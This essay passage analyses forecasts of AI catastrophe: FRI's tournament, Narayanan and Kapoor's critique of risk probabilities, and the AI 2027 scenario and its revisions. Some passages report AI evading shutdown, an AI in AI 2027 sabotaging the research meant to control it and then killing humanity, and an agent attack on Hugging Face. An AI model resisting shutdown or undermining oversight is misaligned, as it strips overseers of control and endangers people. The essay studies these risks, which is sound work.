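The OECD's interviewers did not ask their nine experts how likely a stall in AI was. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has spent several years asking questions of that kind, including how likely AI is to cause human extinction. It has published the answers as numbers, and critics dispute whether governments should consider them at all.

### The 2022 tournament

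FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions whose answers were known within a year or two. The rest were experts, many of them in AI, nuclear weapons or disease. One of the organisers was Tetlock, who had earlier shown that imagining scenarios inflates experts' estimates.

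The tournament had four stages. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them with a team from their own group, moved into mixed teams, and read another team's reasoning. The organisers awarded prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Rewarding accuracy was harder, because no one would survive to be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. Tetlock and two colleagues recommended reciprocal scoring in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). This method rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. If everyone expects the others to work hard at finding the right answer, the best way to predict their answers is to look for the right answer too. The tournament used this method for questions about the years after 2030.

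One question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the organisers defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The full spread was much wider. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* puts the 5th percentile of all participants' answers at about one in a million and the 95th at 37 percent.

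The experts' median is based on only about 30 people, who were not a random sample of AI researchers. Readers commenting on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many people in the effective altruism movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity.

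The form of the question can also greatly affect the estimate. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median extinction risk of 5 percent when asked for a percentage, but about one in 15 million when asked for odds and given examples of very unlikely events. An FRI employee expected the effect to be smaller for people used to probabilities. That is likely, but even a much smaller effect could explain the gap between 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

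### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much, despite four months of discussion and rewards for persuasion. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayesians should. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they will not be embarrassed by the result. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

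Some participants blamed the format. One wrote that exchanging comments online with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames had created no sense of a team, and another wanted to call people and question their assumptions directly.

FRI then ran a smaller, more intensive version, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI, all experts in the field, and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years) fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Debate contributed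 little to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

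That is a small change, partly because nobody can expect to change their mind in a particular direction. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the risk at 25 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of a reassuring event. The estimate falls to 6.2 percent if the event happens and rises to 29.7 percent if it does not. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still 25 percent.

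Much of the disagreement came from more general beliefs. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as humans did on most continents. In effect, the groups had chosen different reference classes, the sets of past cases used to estimate a new one. No evidence expected by 2030 would settle which class AI belongs in.

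### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard such estimates. Their objection is about legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and should not limit their freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it bans companies from releasing powerful AI models openly, for example, it has to tell the people who would have used those models why they should give them up. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to the forecasts as research, or to companies using them.

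A forecaster might justify a probability by pointing to past cases. Insurers do this for car accidents, and their estimates may vary by about 20 percent depending on which drivers they count. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

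A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls as size increases, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either. Some researchers estimate when AI will match people by comparing how much computation it and the brain perform, but these estimates do not address whether people would lose control of AI.

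That leaves subjective probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons tournament participants gave and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer. One suggestion was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

They also give reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting it. This selection is easy to see in *Survey of AI safety leaders*, where 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential security gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. It is harder to tell how much selection affected the superforecasters. Their median was more than sixty times lower, but their question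 covered only extinction.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

Someone who cannot explain a forecast can still cite a good record of past forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that such a record is almost no evidence of how well a person judges very unlikely events.

Suppose two forecasters, F and G, forecast different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G reports 1 percent for anything lower. G may therefore call a one-in-a-million event a one-in-a-hundred event. How many forecasts would it take to be 95 percent sure that F's score will be higher?

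A forecaster's logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. F and G score differently only on events whose true probability *p* is below G's floor, *ε*. On such an event, F's average advantage is roughly *p* ln(*p*/*ε*) + *ε* − *p*. Averaged over all events, the advantage is about *ε*²/4, or 0.000025 when *ε* is 0.01.

Luck affects the scores far more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average over *N* forecasts typically varies by about √(0.1/*N*). That variation shrinks to 0.000025 only when *N* reaches about 160 million, which fits their answer of "on the order of a hundred million". Under the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, F's advantage is only about *ε*³/3, and about a trillion forecasts are needed. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare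 events is "simply empirically undetectable".

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is too strong, because the result depends on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they forecast the same independent events, they score identically on every event with a probability above 1 percent, and most of the luck cancels out when their scores are compared. A similar calculation then gives about 110,000 forecasts, or about 1,100 if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1 percent. G would expect 11 of those 1,100 events to happen, but only five or six would.

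Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If a forecaster gives a 1 percent probability to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1 percent were right, the chance that none would happen would be only about 5 percent. Researchers could run such a test with questions about dam failures, bank collapses and coups in stable countries. It could identify forecasters who never go below 1 percent on anything, but it would not show whether someone who is good at judging dams is also good at judging AI, so the problem of the missing reference class would remain.

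Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules give forecasters a reason to report higher probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Someone with a wide range of estimates also does best to report the mean, which may be far above the median. For example, a person who is 90 percent sure that the risk is one in 10,000, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is one in ten, should report about 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median is closer to what people mean by a "true belief". Even if they are right, a government comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm needs the mean, because most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that the high estimate is correct.

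### Replies in defence of stated probabilities

Molly Hickman, who had worked on the tournament at FRI before joining the forecasting site Metaculus, published a reply pointing out that people who avoid numbers still make claims about likelihood, only less clearly. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to common phrases for likelihood, their answers differed widely. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", and Hickman asks what probability they mean by that word.

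She also denies that lacking a reference class is a reason not to estimate a probability. Nuclear escalation has hardly any precedents, but officials still have to consider what would make it more likely. Estimates that change are also useful to them. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Metaculus forecasters raised their probability of an invasion from 34 percent in mid-December to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides.

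The Ukraine example supports forecasting in general better than it supports forecasting extinction, because events settled the question within three months and Russia had invaded the country before. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a record. Hickman's better argument is that forecasting catastrophe is useful mainly for identifying what would come before it. Forecasters who have to give a number can say how much a large AI-enabled cyberattack would change it, and officials can then watch for such an attack.

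Unreliable estimates are also a problem for people who think the risk is low. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claims that restrictions are unnecessary and would "likely increase" it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a note that the burden of evidence is asymmetric, because people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates, and nobody is proposing restrictions on the grounds that the risk is low.

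This is a reasonable principle for deciding who must justify their position first, but it does not make low estimates more accurate. It also treats the risk as if it imposed nothing on anyone. People who never agreed to let a company expose them to a 1 percent chance of death could ask for a justification too. The advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible has a similar effect, because it rules out any precaution that is worthwhile only when the risk is above, say, 1 percent. A government that follows this advice acts as if the risk were below that threshold.

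Another reader argued that both sides face a difficulty because officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk. For an asteroid, officials can estimate the danger if nobody acts and then subtract the benefit of a space mission. There is no such baseline for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A single probability of doom already includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent it.

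### Ranges and conditions

A range can represent what forecasters know more honestly than a single number. Suppose a minister wants to combine the follow-up project's final estimates of 20 percent and 0.12 percent into one number. The ordinary average is about 10 percent, but the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for estimates that differ by large factors, is about 1.5 percent, so the answer depends heavily on the formula. Reporting "between 0.1 and 20 percent" avoids falsely implying that the experts have agreed.

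Even a range that wide can settle whether to take a precaution that costs very little or one that is ruinously expensive. Several sceptics in the follow-up project found their own low estimates alarming. "For us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote, and another thought a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. The disagreement that took up eight weeks may not matter much for the policies they had in mind.

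Thresholds are another alternative to single numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts considered 24 risks and judged each more than 5 percent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. The experts put 18 of the risks above 10 percent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). However, the definition of catastrophe is very broad. It includes more than a million deaths, but also losses of more than $100 billion, which is about the damage Hurricane Katrina did. These figures and the tournament's 3 percent for extinction therefore refer to very different events.

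FRI has also begun to give separate probabilities for different conditions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' median estimates of the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years.

| Speed of AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

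This resembles the way climate scientists estimate warming for each emissions scenario, except that their estimates come from models and these come from judgement. It separates disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous it would be, which a single figure combines. A minister who expects rapid progress and one who expects slow progress can use the same table. A third minister who gave rapid progress a probability of 0.25 and slow progress the remaining 0.75 would calculate an overall risk of 4 percent by 2100. Ministers may also find it easier to agree on how fast AI is improving than on whether it will kill people, since evidence about its progress arrives every month.

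### Would "plausible" be easier to justify?

Narayanan and Kapoor want officials to stop expressing vague fears as numbers, which other officials then interpret as vague fears again. They mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15 percent. They prefer a blunter 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, although they disagree with it. It calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without giving a probability.

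A government that took this advice might justify a restriction by saying that an AI catastrophe is plausible. That would avoid false precision, but the claim would have trouble passing Narayanan and Kapoor's own test. If "plausible" only means that nothing rules a catastrophe out, few people could reject the claim, but it would justify almost any restriction. An alien landing is also possible, and Narayanan and Kapoor use that example to show that a bare assertion deserves no weight. If "plausible" means that a catastrophe fits what people already believe, the claim will persuade only people who hold those beliefs.

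The version of the plausibility standard that requires evidence does better. An official could tell the public that a named model had tried to avoid shutdown in a test, describe the test and publish the results. Citizens could examine that explanation in a way they cannot examine a median of 3 percent. But reasonable people would still disagree about whether behaviour in a test makes a catastrophe plausible, just as they disagree about its probability. The sceptics in the follow-up project said such demonstrations would change their estimates, while theoretical arguments mostly did not.

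The evidence makes the official's explanation acceptable, and an official can present the same evidence with a probability attached. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to saying this when they ask forecasters to explain their process, and praise the tournament for doing so. The probability also tells people how likely the official thinks a catastrophe is given the evidence, which the word "plausible" does not. A company that has to withhold a model could then argue that the test result justifies 0.1 percent, not 5 percent, and that 0.1 percent is too low for a ban.

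Narayanan and Kapoor rightly warn that people take a risk more seriously when it comes with a number, because numbers usually come from a method. But a government panel that certifies a future as plausible may also give it undue authority.

### How the AI questions turned out

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group had given to four outcomes that AI later achieved. Three are scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

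| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The four outcomes were far from independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. If they amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of roughly three. Treating them as independent and multiplying the ratios of the two columns would give a factor of about 65. Four results this closely related are also too few to measure either group's calibration on AI.

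The experts may have done better on the AI questions because they expected more technological change in general, rather than because they had special insight into AI. They also expected more change than the superforecasters did in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

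Individually, members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the existing trend. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, and the participants' median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. This supports combining many people's estimates, at least on short-term questions.

The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would help show whose long-term estimates to trust, but so far it has not. Correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about risks by 2100 were all close to zero. On this evidence, a minister has no good reason to prefer the experts' 3 percent to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, or the reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested giving more weight to the forecasting experts, if to anyone, because they usually outperform specialists,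 but the AI results weaken that advice.

### The June 2026 update on timelines

FRI now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

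The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 40 percent (half of 80 percent), not 50 percent, because the 2050 estimate assumes that AGI arrives this century. The overall probability reaches 50 percent in about 2057, based on a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The question also concerns what panelists will agree on, which may differ from what is true. According to comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct an earlier report that presented answers to such questions as plain probabilities.

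Even so, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had the previous summer, and the superforecasters had raised their estimates about twice as much. The forecasters may still be adjusting too slowly. The panel predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI systems would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80 percent reliability, up from an hour and a half when the survey began in April. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported three hours and six minutes for a new Anthropic model.

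A larger surprise came in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. If the experts had thought success equally likely in each year from 2026 to 2040, they would have given it a chance of only about 6 percent in the first year.

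Faster progress matters for the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk, because in 2022 they said how much it depended on AGI. Hadshar, who summarized the tournament's AI results with FRI, reports a later survey of 78 of them. Their median for extinction by 2100 was 0.225 percent, rising to 1 percent if AGI arrived by 2070. Taken at face value, those figures imply a probability of no more than about 0.23 for AGI by 2070. In 2026 the median expert's answers implied about 0.6 by 2065, and the superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier. The two surveys defined AGI differently, and medians do not combine exactly, but a superforecaster who kept the 1 percent and adopted the new timeline would now put the risk of extinction at about 0.6 percent. That is nearly three times the earlier figure, but still far below the 20 percent that the concerned group gave for existential catastrophe.

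## AI 2027, a detailed story with probabilities attached

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave both a story and numbers, unlike the forecasters in FRI's tournament, who offered very little story, and the OECD and British teams, who offered no numbers. They called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, and described month by month how it might happen.

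Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI. He resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and he now runs a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project. His co-author Eli Lifland has a strong forecasting record, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
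| 2025 | AI assistants prove unreliable, while coding agents start to change programmers' work |
| Early 2026 | An invented American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to improve its algorithms 50 percent faster |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalise its AI research and concentrates its chips in one place |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, and 10,000 people protest in Washington |
| Early 2027 | AI comes close to automating all coding, and China steals OpenBrain's model |
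| Rest of 2027 | AI takes over AI research and becomes much better than the best people at every cognitive task |

By late 2027 the AI has aims of its own and seems to be sabotaging the research meant to control it. An employee leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, work continues at full speed. The AI gives its successors its own aims, robots build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer method of building AI, and the method works.

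Lifland explained the two endings in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk. The authors thought the race ending more likely, but added a second because they wanted to show what success might look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. They also tried to write an ending in which a much longer pause solved the problem, but gave up because they could not make the international politics seem realistic. Lifland considers that failure worth knowing about, and it is some evidence, but what five people can write convincingly depends on what they already believe about China and the United States.

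### How likely the authors thought it was

The *AI 2027* website calls the story its authors' "best guess" and gives their goal as "predictive accuracy". But 2027 was already earlier than any of them expected on balance. While they were writing, Kokotajlo's median date for the explosion in AI capabilities moved from 2027 to 2028. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely single year and, as Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, because it would be "annoying to change". The most likely year can have a probability of only 0.2 if the rest is spread thinly over many other years.

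The other authors had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance that AI would move at least that fast. One of the authors described it similarly in a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, a rival forecast.

The whole story was much less likely than that, because of the conjunction rule. Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the AI acquiring the particular aims it has in the story. If the figure was 15 percent and did not depend on speed, the speed and the aims together had a probability of about 3 percent. The story also includes a stolen model and a leaked memo, which make the whole less likely still.

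He told AXRP that the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They tried to choose the most likely option on the big questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how involved the government would get. They accepted that many smaller details would be wrong.

A writer who chooses the likeliest option at every step can end up with a story that is too uneventful. Lifland gives the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any given month, most likely nothing extraordinary will happen, but over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one extraordinary event is about 63 percent. Lifland thinks AI 2027 should probably have included more such events, although each would have given critics an easy target.

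### Why they wrote one concrete story

The authors found most claims about the future of AI frustratingly vague. Working through a whole sequence of events made them notice questions they had missed, and specific predictions would let people check years later who had been right. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The authors also planned to pay prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

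Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario in August 2021, covering the years to 2026. In it he predicted American limits on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step. Astral Codex Ten also lists its errors, including a wave of AI propaganda that never came. The record is impressive for a scenario written more than a year before ChatGPT, but it is a single case, and people would probably have forgotten the scenario if its predictions had turned out badly.

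The detail exposes assumptions. In the mid-2026 chapter, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power and devotes almost half of it to a single group of researchers. A reader who knows Chinese industry can say exactly what is wrong with that. If AI 2027 had said only that an arms race was plausible, readers would have had much less to argue with.

### The model behind the date

An appendix to the story forecasts when AI will write software better than the best human programmers. It extends METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length takes less time than the last, as in the OECD's fastest scenario. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, an endless series of doublings takes only 40 months in total (4 ÷ 0.1). After that, AI in the model can complete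 tasks of any length.

Critics who worked through the model in 2025 objected that a curve like this hardly depends on how good AI is at the start. On the figures above, AI that starts with 15-minute tasks reaches tasks of 20,000 hours, or about ten years' work, in 33 months, while AI that starts with 15-second tasks takes 36 months. If every doubling took four months, the weaker start would add almost two years.

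Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to change the model's write-up. The authors also found that a graph they had shared showed the wrong curve. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that forecasting from task lengths has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what length of task corresponds to automating a programmer's job, or whether any finite length does, and people disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up.

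Another objection was that the model only formalised what its authors already believed, so it had little to offer anyone who doubted their assumptions. Lifland's account mostly supports this. He told AXRP that the date forecasts came late in the project and mainly explained the authors' reasoning, because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken too much work. The forecasts did affect the spacing of some milestones. But the model and the story relied on the same opinions, so the model was not independent support for the story.

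The newer method is easier to dispute. The full model is more complicated, but a simple version depends on three numbers that a sceptic can challenge. It starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put this at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that companies could do without human programmers once uplift reached 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the starting uplift is 1.2, at the upper end of what a METR study found, the date moves to 2029. If it is 2 but the doubling time is three and a half months, roughly what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date moves to late 2027.

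### Grading 2025 and 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions for 2025. For each measure, they compared how fast the world had moved with how fast the story had moved. On average, the world had moved at about 65 percent of the story's pace.

| Measure | Story | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
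| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation of a leading AI company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent instead. They judged that most of the descriptive passages were on pace, but the AI Futures Project concedes that some were already true at publication.

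The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that matters most to the plot. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, pointed out that this speed-up was only 17 percent of the prediction, and that the 65 percent mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. One author replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Another reply, on the AI Futures Project blog, said the grade was arguably too harsh. A METR trial published after the story had shown that AI was helping programmers less in early 2025 than the authors thought, so they had started from too high a figure. That explains the low grade but does not really excuse it, since someone who overestimates what AI can do now will tend to expect the next steps too soon.

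By August 2026, the authors estimated that AI progress was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. They judged the chapter on China less accurate, because the Chinese government did not seem to have merged its AI companies. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen.

These grades are weak evidence about the most disputed part of the story. AI 2027 based its account of 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends, and warned that its forecasts became substantially more uncertain after that. Someone who expected steady progress and no intelligence explosion could have made many of the same predictions for 2025. Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Respondents to a survey that year expected a score of 88 percent on the coding test by December, but the best model reached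 81.

### How the dates moved

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Explosion in AI capabilities | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Explosion in AI capabilities | 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Companies would sooner lose their programmers than AI coding tools | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Companies would sooner rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI | End of 2028 |
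| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

The rows are hard to compare because the milestone changes between them, but the dates clearly moved later and then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Lifland's forecast moved earlier by a similar amount that spring.

The last revision was the largest. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the increase. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. This put the real speedup five months ahead of the story. They all now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar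 work before 2028.

In August, Lifland wrote that his old median of 2030 for superhuman coding looked better than the December 2028 date from AI 2027's model. Three months later, he expected AI to take over all of AI research in 2027, which made even the model's date look too late.

METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues also wrote quickly and warned of possible errors. Their simpler methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They rely heavily on one report, although they say other evidence influenced them too.

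Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had been below 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model. Either something unlikely had happened or the model was wrong, and they looked for errors in it.

### A forecast, a warning or a work of fiction?

Readers disagreed about what kind of work *AI 2027* was. The Star's newspaper column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it a forecast in the headline and a "detailed fictional scenario" in the text. *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a podcast for an audience interested in law and national security, presented it as a hypothetical evolution of AI. The psychologist Gary Marcus dismissed it as a "work of fiction". Some sceptics found each of its main elements plausible but the whole unlikely, and these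 judgments are consistent.

Alexander explained in the announcement, from the first day, that 2027 was the authors' most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. But far fewer people read announcements than titles, and many seem to have remembered little about the odds beyond the year in the title. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website repeating the qualification "to prevent misunderstandings".

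Officials also paid attention. Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reproduces his five-minute talk, which did not mention the story. He described a real attack by about a thousand AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He asked for more transparency, and for companies to cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from about half to, for example, a tenth. He also gave a 50 percent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028, and six weeks later he thought 2027 more likely than not. A senator can quickly update a probability like that, but the authors had found it too much trouble to move their story by a year.

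Montgomery and Nelson (2020) had criticised this genre years before in *The rise of the futurists*, a Brookings Institution report. They describe "futurethink" as the use of fictional scenarios to predict what AI and other new technologies will do. Its practitioners often switch from asking how probable an outcome is to asking what is possible and how much it would matter. According to the Brookings summary, this switch avoids some errors people make with probabilities but leaves room for many other biases.

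*AI 2027* fits the first half of that description, since it uses fiction to predict and draws on war games. It does not make the switch, because it still estimates probabilities, and later updates have revised them. But its readers could easily make the switch themselves. Someone who remembers the biological weapon but has forgotten the "80th percentile" is thinking about what is possible and how bad it would be. Nobody seems to have measured whether reading the story raised people's estimates, but the experiments on vivid scenarios suggest that it did.

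### Using stories to find the questions

Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, has proposed using scenarios and forecasts together. Planners would test a strategy against several scenarios. If it worked in some but not others, they would ask forecasters which set of scenarios is more likely. This is one practical form of the combination that Ramírez and Selin hoped for.

In the simplest version, planners combine three possible dates for human-level AI with three levels of difficulty in making it safe, which gives nine scenarios. Considering the two together matters because people might want AI sooner if it is easy to make safe, but would want more time if it is hard. As with Battelle's method, adding variables soon produces too many combinations. One study with 14 variables had more than 15 million combinations, which the researchers reduced to four by surveying experts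 about each variable.

*AI 2027* covers two of those millions of combinations in enough detail to be a good source of questions. Will a foreign government steal a leading model? Will a company find its AI sabotaging safety research, and will the company stop if it does? Forecasters can give each of these a probability and a deadline. Something like this has begun with an annual survey, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, that partly tracks whether an "AI 2027 worldview" is coming true. Its respondents underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half, an error that could be found only because they had given figures.

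Combining a story with probabilities made AI 2027 easier to check. The dated details let outsiders find mistakes, and the probabilities showed how surprised the authors should be if the story turned out wrong. The combination did much less to stop readers from confusing a vivid story with a likely one, because the probabilities were mostly in appendices, blog posts and later interviews. It would have been easy to print the probability of each major turn in the story beside the relevant paragraph, where the website already has a panel for figures such as computing power.

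AI 2027 also attaches its most careful probabilities to dates, but its ending depends on a choice about whether to slow down. Since August 2026, its authors' forecasts have explicitly assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Their model can now estimate how long a cut in computing power would delay automated research. The senators would need that estimate before ordering a cut, but they would also need to know how much safer the delay would make people. They can't learn that from a story in which a few months happen to be enough.

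## Plausibility as a test in AI safety rules

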